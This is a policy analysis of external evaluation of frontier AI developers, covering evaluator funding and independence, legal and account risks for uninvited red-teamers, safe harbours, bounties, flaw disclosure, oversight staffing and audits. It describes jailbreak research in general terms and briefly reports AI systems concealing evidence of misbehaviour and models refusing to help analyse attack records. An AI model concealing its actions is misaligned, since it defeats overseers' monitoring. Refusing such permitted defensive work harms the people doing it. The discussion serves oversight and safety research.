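Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society, and set requirements for assessors' skills and security.

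This is close to the central payment used in Gujarat, and it would remove the most direct financial pressure, but not the industry's collective interest in lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers themselves run, to bring the founders together and provide the first money. A fund that starts this way would need a board that the contributors can't dominate. Each company would also need to commit to paying for several years whatever the reports conclude, so that it couldn't stop contributing because it disliked one.

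Paying evaluators from a pool helps only a little if developers still choose them from a list. In the example of the five honest evaluators, random assignment would give an expected estimate of 6.2%. If the developer could reject one evaluator and rejected the most pessimistic, the expected estimate would fall to 3.75%. A developer does need a way to object to an evaluator with poor security or a direct conflict of interest. It could give its reasons to the fund or a government institute and let that body decide.

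Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because few organisations can do the work. If only two teams understand a danger, choosing between them at random offers little protection, and including unqualified teams would make the reports worse. Random assignment might work best for the more routine parts of an assessment, such as rerunning a developer's tests or reading a random sample of transcripts. A second team could then repeat some of the first team's work, as the technical staff did with the pollution readings.

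Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating evaluators after a set period. Rotation would make evaluators less inclined to protect a long relationship with the company, and those who know they will be leaving anyway have less reason to fear losing access. But a new team would need weeks to learn the company's systems. Overlapping terms, with one evaluator starting a few months before another leaves, would reduce the time lost.

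### Cooling-off periods and published contracts

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods to stop people from moving straight between a developer and its evaluator, in either direction. In a field this small, a ban as long as the journal's 48 months would keep out needed expertise, since many of the people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer.

AI evaluators could copy a less strict rule from medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how OpenAI's monitors work while colleagues who never worked there decide whether the monitors are good enough. An evaluator who starts job talks with the company being assessed should leave the assessment, because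 the temptation to favor the company is obvious and somebody else can usually take over.

Publishing contracts would be the easiest remedy. OpenAI has released excerpts, and Apollo Research has described its terms in detail, but readers would learn more from a full list of who pays, who can end the work, what the evaluator may examine, and on what grounds the developer may redact. Evaluators could also publish a log of the access they requested and the answers they got, with sensitive details removed. If Apollo Research and OpenAI had kept such a log, their December dispute would have been much easier to judge.

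If developers published their terms with evaluators, each evaluator could demand the best terms anyone else has received. Developers may object that this would make every negotiation harder, but it would benefit the public. For example, Apollo Research could cite METR's right to publish without a veto from Anthropic, and OpenAI would have to explain why its own assessors should accept less.

Publication can expose bad terms but can't make a developer improve them. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could run the channel and publicise complaints, but it couldn't fine a developer or force it to restore access, whereas the Gujarat plants faced both threats.

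## Research the developer did not invite

A developer that chooses its evaluators also influences what they study, because it can leave out researchers who would ask awkward questions. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation-supported study of six developers, found that the companies brought in outsiders before release mainly where this suited their own priorities, such as biosecurity at Anthropic and Inflection. A company is much less likely to commission a study of whether its product copies artists' work.

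The artist Reid Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus tested the image generator Midjourney without an invitation and concluded that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so the report of the suspensions is partly his own.

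### From discovery to publication

A linguist at an American university might suspect that a chatbot will write scam messages in Bengali, although it refuses in English. She could apply to the developer for research access, but in 2024 a review took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI, and some programmes never told applicants they had been rejected. She might pay for an ordinary account instead.

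To test her idea, the researcher has to ask the model for scam messages hundreds of times, which the developer's usage policy forbids. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the developer cannot tell a safety researcher from a criminal at this stage. If the developer closes her account, she also loses access for every other project that uses the model. She may not be able to open a new account, because some developers also block the user's credit card and email address.

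Suppose she keeps her account and gets a usable scam message in 12 of 200 Bengali attempts and none of 200 English ones. She has to decide whom to tell. The developer is an obvious choice, but other companies may have built products on the same model. According to Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the 2024 workshop on outside evaluation that conventional security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, whereas he handled AI flaws ad hoc, by writing a paper and posting it online.

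Publication brings more problems. If the developer changes a filter before a reviewer tries to repeat a researcher's results, the reviewer may get different answers without knowing why. Other researchers need her exact prompts to check her work, but if she publishes them, scammers can use them too. Longpre and colleagues found that cautious researchers sometimes share findings only with close contacts, so the people who could act on them may never hear of them.

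It is hard to know how much research these obstacles prevent. Longpre and colleagues based their description on informal discussions among themselves and with their peers, and they acknowledge that this left out people who had been deterred. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Many uninvited researchers still published ways around models' safeguards, such as using less common languages. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, told the workshop that real examples of deterred research would help make the case for that protection. This suggests that there were few good examples.

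Some researchers avoid the risk of a ban by studying open-weight models on their own computers, but this steers them away from the closed models that many people use.

Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work even when nobody closes an account. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that frontier models from commercial providers refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the July attack because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

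### Hacking and copyright law

Whether the linguist has broken the law depends on how she got her results. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to use a database does not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who types forbidden questions into her own account has probably broken only her contract with the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen consider this arguable but not settled, and the argument is weaker for a researcher who gets around a technical barrier.

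Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers won an exemption, and in 2023 others petitioned for one to study bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms and not from Section 1201. On that view, changing copyright law would do little to help a researcher whose account has been closed.

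In 2022, the US Justice Department announced a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. This may not help the linguist, because a chatbot writing scam messages is not obviously a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

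European researchers can't count on clear legal protection. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise attacks on computer systems but only suggests that they provide legal ways to report security gaps. The more recent Cyber Resilience Act encourages countries to protect security researchers from prosecution and civil liability but doesn't require it, so a researcher's protection may depend on the country she works in.

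Most examples of legal threats over AI research involve commercial disputes. OpenAI, for instance, accused the *New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper used tests of ChatGPT in its copyright lawsuit. Midjourney's terms warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". An academic who only types questions into a chatbot is much more likely to lose her account than to be sued. But she has to weigh a small chance of ruinous legal costs against the modest reward of publishing another paper, and her university's lawyers may advise her not to take the risk.

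### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows the developer's disclosure rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

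The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, would not restrict research merely because it might harm the company's interests, and would offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it suspended. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access to the model. If a researcher misused this access, the organisation that approved them would be responsible.

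Researchers, for their part, would have to test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and stop if they came across private data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The linguist would need both halves of the proposal. With only the legal protection, the developer could still close her account halfway through the study, and with only the technical protection, she could finish the study and then be sued over it. Neither would protect her from criminal prosecution, because a company can't promise that on the government's behalf. This matters most for image generators, since creating some kinds of image is a crime in some places whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their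 own.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that their existing protections for researchers mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

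OpenAI and Cohere were partial exceptions. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models but made no explicit legal promise, according to the researchers' own summary of their proposal, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, but it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered.

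### What developers offered by 2026

Anthropic still offered researchers only narrow protection in 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which remained on its website in June 2026, covers technical faults in the company's websites and apps and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The safe harbour applies only to research under this policy, and only if Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, so the linguist could tell the company what she had found, but the policy doesn't clearly protect the testing she did to find it.

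The policy is more generous in other ways. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, and says it will never try to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written notice first and sets no fixed deadline for giving it. The 2024 proposal would instead have the two sides agree on a period in advance.

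HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January for companies to adopt. Companies that do so commit, among other things, not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. This could make protection more consistent, because researchers would no longer have to interpret a different policy for each company. However, CyberScoop's article on the launch names no developer that had adopted it, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as generally controlling outside security research more tightly.

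Public rankings could put pressure on developers to improve their policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether a developer has a clear process for reporting flaws and whether it discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. The second criterion covers disclosure rather than protection, so a developer that openly reserved the right to sue every researcher would seem to satisfy its wording.

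### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic have also extended bug bounties to AI flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as conventional security flaws. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier biological-risk bounty into an ongoing private programme. Anthropic runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards regardless of the harmful request. The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's disclosure policy.

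| Programme | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological-safety challenge, for up to $50,000 | Participants apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its filters | Narrow jailbreaks don't qualify |
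| Anthropic disclosure policy | Security faults in websites and apps | Excludes adversarial testing of models |

The linguist's discovery fits none of these well, because it isn't a universal jailbreak and doesn't let anyone take over another person's agent. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". She might show harm, but a general weakness in Bengali may have no discrete fix.

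A bounty also depends on a measurable threshold. OpenAI pays for attacks that hijack a user's agent through hidden instructions only if they work at least 50% of the time. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works 20% of the time, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 agents could expect to hijack about 200.

Bounties only partly solve the problem of invitation, because the developer still decides which flaws earn money. They work best when the developer already knows what kind of flaw it wants people to find. The biological bounty's confidentiality agreement may be justified, since publishing a working universal jailbreak could help someone misuse the model. But a participant who thinks the developer has ignored a danger may be less free to say so than an uninvited researcher with an ordinary account.

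### A clearing house for AI flaws

A researcher who has legal protection still needs to know what to report and where to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors, proposes a system for coordinated flaw disclosure. Its three main parts, according to Longpre and Appel's summary, are a standard report form, rules of engagement for researchers and developers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes reports to everyone affected.

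In the form, called an AI Flaw Report, the researcher states which system has the flaw, when they observed it, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. The form also includes tags that help developers decide what to repair first. For a flaw in a model's answers, the researcher should say how often it occurs, because a developer could learn much more from measured rates than from a screenshot of one bad answer. The linguist would report a rate of 6% in Bengali, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%, and no cases in 200 English attempts.

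Under the rules of engagement, developers would commit not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and let researchers track what happened to each report. Many companies provide only an email address, which makes this difficult.

The coordination centre would be most useful when a flaw affects several companies. Suppose the same Bengali prompts work on models from three developers. One repairs its model in two weeks, another needs two months, and the third doesn't answer. Under Anthropic's policy, the linguist would send a separate report to each company and might have to negotiate three publication dates. If the fastest developer announced its repair in detail, it could expose customers of the other two. The centre could set a single date, consider requests for more time, and alert companies that had built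 products on the models.

People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, universities and nonprofits, worked on the proposal. This suggests that some people at developers see the need for coordination, but it doesn't commit their employers to taking part. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose business is running reporting programmes, were also involved and could profit if developers adopted the idea. A centre would also create a new danger, because its list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. It would have to protect reports as carefully as the developers do, and perhaps keep the most dangerous details out of its main database.

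### Flaws without patches

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company usually issues a patch (code that corrects the fault), and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it. A deadline for publication stops the company from delaying forever, and publication does limited damage because users can protect themselves.

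A flaw in a language model may have no equivalent of a software patch. The developer could train its chatbot to refuse the linguist's Bengali prompts, and she could test the change. If the model refused in all of 50 independent attempts, that would be good evidence that the developer had at least reduced the problem for those prompts. But different wording, or another language, might still get an answer. The training could also make the model refuse to tell a Bengali speaker how to recognise a scam.

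If the flaw is still there after 90 days, publishing the prompts would help scammers, but keeping quiet would leave the public unaware and remove pressure on the developer to fix it. The linguist could publish the failure rate and her general method, and give the exact prompts only to people who need to check them. Companies that use the model could then warn customers or stop offering it in Bengali. This would work less well when the method is easy to copy, since naming the weak language may tell scammers enough.

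Even if the developer and the linguist agree on the 6%, they may disagree about how serious the flaw is. The developer might argue that scammers can easily write their own messages. The linguist might reply that a chatbot lets one person write thousands of them in a language that the developer's filters handle badly. At the 2024 workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version of coordinated disclosure with an adjudication process for such disputes. Adjudicators would need to understand the people affected as well as the software. If they couldn't agree, publishing both assessments would be more useful than a single severity score.

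Some AI flaws can be handled like software flaws. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, argued at the workshop that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. If an agent leaks a password because of faulty code, the normal process of reporting and patching should work well. It makes sense to keep that process for such faults and add new procedures for flaws in the model's behaviour.

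### Subsidised access

Research access programmes also address the cost of research. Running thousands of prompts on several models can be expensive, especially for universities in poorer countries. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered subsidised access to researchers who applied.

The companies also donated through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme that distributes computing power and model access. Microsoft donated $20 million in computing credits and OpenAI donated $1.25 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also donated model credits, but not for research on model safety. Donors can therefore limit what researchers study even when a public body chooses the researchers.

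Subsidies don't necessarily protect researchers' accounts from bans, but developers can protect them when they want to. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided models for a public red-teaming exercise, with access designed so that inappropriate prompts would not lead to bans. Participants used secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting flaws. The exercise is good evidence that a technical safe harbour can work for a short, supervised event, but weaker evidence that one would work for thousands of people testing models at home for months.

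### A legal right to data

A legal right of access would give researchers something to rely on when a company didn't want to help. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides one for research on very large online platforms and search engines:

1. A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator for online services, with a plan to study a systemic risk in the EU.
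2. The coordinator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish her results free of charge.
3. If she qualifies, the coordinator in the country where the platform is based sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously threaten security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
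5. The coordinator decides whether to change the request.

The company can object, but it doesn't choose the researcher and can't refuse merely because the study might embarrass it, which is a major advantage over a voluntary programme.

Harrington and Vermeulen argue that Article 40 could cover AI models built into very large platforms, including products from Microsoft, Google and Meta. In 2024, the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used this article to ask Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot chatbot, before the detailed procedure for such requests existed.

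That procedure took effect on 29 October 2025, but early enforcement concerned a simpler part of Article 40 that covers public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this data too difficult for researchers to obtain. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. A regulator can punish a company that obstructs researchers, which no voluntary programme can do. These cases are not evidence that the newer route to private data works. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many requests coordinators approve, how long companies take to respond, and how often trade secrets prevent useful access.

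Article 40 would give the linguist only part of what she needs. Records from a large platform might show how often people ask a chatbot for scam messages in Bengali, which she couldn't learn from her own account. But the article only grants a right to data, so it wouldn't let her fine-tune the model or protect her account from suspension. It also wouldn't apply to a model unconnected to a very large platform or search engine. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independently run programme of structured access to the models themselves, which they think would probably require government action.

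### Bad actors and weak reports

A safe harbour could give criminals an excuse, because anyone caught asking a model for a computer virus could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, not on what people call themselves. Someone who harmed others, broke the law or failed to report a flaw could not use the safe harbour as a defence.

This answer is convincing for the legal half of the proposal, since a court or company can examine what somebody did before deciding whether to protect them. It is less convincing for the technical half, because a developer may need to stop a dangerous user immediately and can't simply believe everyone who claims to be a researcher. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 accounts for suspicious requests, and ten belong to researchers. If all ten say so, and half of the other 990 users make the same claim, only about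 2% of the claims will be true.

Requiring advance approval by a university and limiting the most dangerous tests to people who have passed stricter checks would help reduce the risk of misuse. A linguist could then study scam messages with little supervision, while a biologist testing a model's knowledge of viruses would need much closer monitoring. Independent appeals would matter most for researchers without a university's support. A dishonest researcher could still report a flaw properly and secretly keep what the model had revealed. But banning honest researchers doesn't stop criminals, who can already open ordinary accounts.

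Open reporting could also overwhelm developers with worthless reports, especially now that people can produce them with AI. Under a security-reporting programme it retired in May 2026, Anthropic required a working demonstration of every flaw and reserved the right to close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI (Anthropic, 2026).

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe real flaws, and needs half an hour to check each one. Its staff spend 500 hours checking them, or ten hours per real flaw. If a stricter form deters 80% of the worthless reports and 10% of the good ones, the developer receives 235 reports, 45 of which describe real flaws. Checking them takes about 118 hours, or less than three hours per real flaw.

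The stricter form would save a lot of time but miss five real flaws. The reports of those flaws might come from ordinary users who noticed something important but didn't know how to measure it. Developers could keep a short form for these users and let a coordination centre or volunteer researchers do the follow-up tests. A Bengali speaker who received one alarming answer could then report it without running 200 trials, and someone like the linguist could find out whether it was a fluke.

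## Whether outsiders can relieve the shortage of oversight capacity

Somebody has to run the tests, read the transcripts and check the flaw reports, and few people have the skills. Oversight capacity means the skilled people, time, money, computing power and access available for checking AI developers. Supporters of outside research say it adds to this capacity, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

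1. Governments don't have enough skilled people to check frontier developers themselves.
2. Outside organisations can recruit some people whom governments can't.
3. One outside organisation can use the same tests and knowledge at several developers.
4. Regulators need less labour to supervise outside checkers than to do the checking.
5. So regulators who rely partly on outsiders can get more checking done.

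### The size of the shortage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-staffed public body in the field. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. That is roughly one a month since it opened in November 2023. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 but only £60 million for each of the four years after that, and inflation will gradually reduce what that money can buy.

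The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. (At $1.30 to the pound, £60 million is nearly eight times $10 million, so the ratio depends on what one counts.)

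CAISI has also lost standing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still had no permanent leader.

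In 2025, the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Far fewer were available to examine models, because the staff included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office promotes the use of AI as well as supervising it.

Among the nonprofits, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. METR's output shows that funding is slow to produce finished assessments. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has nine entries for 2025, including three for Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement, but only two for January to late September 2026. In those months of 2026, METR was doing deeper work on fewer models, and it was also reviewing risk reports, attacking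 monitoring systems and investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Developers clearly have far more people than their checkers do, but estimates of how many more are less reliable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's claim that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on its safety. The second number is hard to believe when AISI alone has over 100 technical staff, unless the film defined safety work very narrowly.

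### What 24 person-months can cover

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, in which a team of six worked inside the company for four months. That total of 24 person-months is a useful unit for measuring labour.

Suppose four developers each release three important models a year, and each model needs checking for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, escape from human control, and automated AI research. That makes 48 assessments. If Apollo Research's 24 person-months had to cover all of them, each would get half a person-month, or about ten working days of one person's time.

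Apollo Research is using all 24 person-months on one developer and, broadly, one danger. The table shows how many full-time people the 48 assessments would need, depending on how deep each one goes.

| Work on each assessment | Person-months each | Person-months in total | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people for one month | 3 | 144 | 12 |
| Six people for two months | 12 | 576 | 48 |
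| Six people for four months | 24 | 1,152 | 96 |

These totals leave out management, security, repeated checks and every danger not on the list, such as discrimination or harm to users' mental health. They also leave out Chinese developers. Still, 96 people is not an impossible number. AISI has about that many technical staff, although they have other work to do.

The cost is manageable too. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, 96 people would cost about $38 million a year, and METR's $71 million could pay for nearly two years if METR did nothing else. Computing would add a good deal, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, so the industry could afford it. Finding 96 people who can do the work, and getting developers to give them access, looks much harder than paying them.

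Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's six staff at Anthropic to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the number of embedded evaluators should rise as models become more capable. The table supports him if the aim is to audit the whole company. Six people could still check a few important claims thoroughly, provided they say which claims they did not check.

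### Where the extra people would come from

Governments have trouble hiring experts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". A nonprofit can offer higher pay than most civil services, hire foreigners more easily, and keep its staff when an administration changes.

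But outside organisations draw on much the same people as AI developers, so a hire that strengthens one organisation can take expertise from another. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before founding the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and he is now head of AI safety at CAISI.

Suppose a new evaluation organization hires 20 people: eight from developers, six from government institutes and six from other fields. The number of people working on oversight outside the developers rises by only 14, because the institutes lose six. If the eight from developers were already doing safety work, the total number of people working on safety rises by only six. Moving a safety researcher from a developer to an evaluation organization doesn't increase that total, as training somebody new would, but it can still be worthwhile because the researcher gains the freedom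 to publish unwelcome findings.

External access adds the most oversight capacity when it brings in people who were not already doing this work. A virologist, an accident investigator or a Bengali linguist may never want a career in AI safety, but might spend three months on a project. Uninvited researchers also add labour without anyone having to hire them. Organisations that recruit only machine-learning specialists will find it difficult to grow without taking staff from other organisations.

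Existing evaluators also work for governments, so a count of capacity can include the same hours twice. METR, for example, partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These arrangements make good use of scarce experts, but hours that METR's staff spend helping the European AI Office aren't available for work with Anthropic.

### Sharing tests between developers

The third premise is stronger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers in a single exercise, according to METR's progress report, and no developer could have done that alone. If a test takes ten person-months to build and one to run on each company's model, four companies that each build their own will need 44 person-months, while a shared evaluator will need 14. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free, so anyone can avoid duplicating some of this work.

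Sharing tests and evaluators has two drawbacks. A mistake in a shared test affects every developer that uses it, as happened with Irregular's hacking exercises. Developers may also not allow the sharing. In October, Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at competitors, which would eliminate most of the saving.

Evaluators also take up the developer's staff time. If each evaluator needs three hours of employees' time a week, 24 evaluators at one company will take 72 hours, or about two full-time employees. A large company can spare that much time in total, but the questions will keep going to the few engineers who run the monitors or investigate incidents. These engineers have safety work of their own, so the company may struggle to spare them. Developers could reduce the burden by keeping better records, so that evaluators could look up routine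 facts.

### Checking the checkers

A regulator could leave most of the work to private auditors and supervise them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The proposed body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

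If this body repeated a tenth of the 1,152 person-months in the largest estimate, it would need about ten people rather than 96. But they would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors they were checking, because someone who can't design a good test for deception is unlikely to recognise a bad one. A regulator without such people could confirm only that the auditor had filled in the forms. The fourth premise is therefore right about how many regulators are needed, but misleading about how skilled they must be. A commentary on Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise. Using outside auditors doesn't make that any less necessary.

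### AI agents as reviewers

Some review work is too much for any realistic number of people. Many of the nearly 1,200 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and more than 30 working years for the whole set. METR and Redwood had three people and a few weeks, so they had to use AI agents, even though the agents made errors.

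*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating audit procedures wherever feasible, so that auditors can repeat them as a company's systems change. It also suggests letting an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive for the auditors to see. Auditors could then learn from evidence that developers now withhold, though they would have to trust the AI system's summary.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. An AI reviewer catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, which is another 198. Human reviewers then have to read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000, but they don't see the 10 that the AI reviewer missed.

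They should also read some of the 9,712 transcripts that the AI reviewer passed, which include the ten it missed. If they read 300 at random, they have about a 73% chance of finding none of the ten. Finding no bad transcripts in a sample of that size would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of the passed transcripts were bad, so nearly 100 could remain. The AI reviewer makes the task possible, but people can't prove that it worked without reading many more transcripts.

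The AI reviewer may also fail in the same way as the agents it reviews, particularly if they run on the same model. Investigators can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model and planting known examples of misbehaviour to see whether the reviewer catches them. They also need records that the agents can't alter. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as any other security-critical system, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

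At present, AI agents seem best at sorting records, rerunning tests and comparing a company's claims with its logs. Skilled people still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to support a claim, and to ask an engineer why nobody acted on an alert. Developers are also automating their own work, so the number of records to review will keep growing.

### What an audit should promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, meant to show how much checking was involved when a company "passed an audit". The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1, where auditors mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, and that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can judge risk across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still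 research goals.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and lapse if they stopped being true. For example, an auditor who approved a coding agent that had no internet access would have to reassess it if the company connected it to the internet. Boards would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

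This is a sensible scheme. The expiry rule is especially good because a developer can change a model a week after an audit. But higher levels require more work from auditors, who are already scarce. If a regulator demanded AAL-2 from every leading developer next year, auditors might lower their standards to meet the demand. To address this, the proposal calls for tiered accreditation, so that new auditors could start with easier work. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all expect business from it.

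The scheme also depends on someone acting on the audit results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes relying partly on customers and insurers. For example, governments could buy AI only from audited developers and require those developers to carry explicit insurance against AI-related risks. These pressures could work without a new safety regulator, although a company could choose to give up a contract and carry on as before.

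### Who has to act on a finding

CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that evaluations can have little effect when nobody has to act on them. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI had apparently tested Mythos only days before the model went offline. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, which came out of a contest between the president's advisers. Nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

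The EU's AI Act provides a clearer route. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to determine whether it complies, if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access for them to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse access or disobey. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since August 2026.

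Because the Commission chooses the experts, a developer can't pick a lenient one. The AI Office still needs staff who can recognise a good expert and know what to ask.

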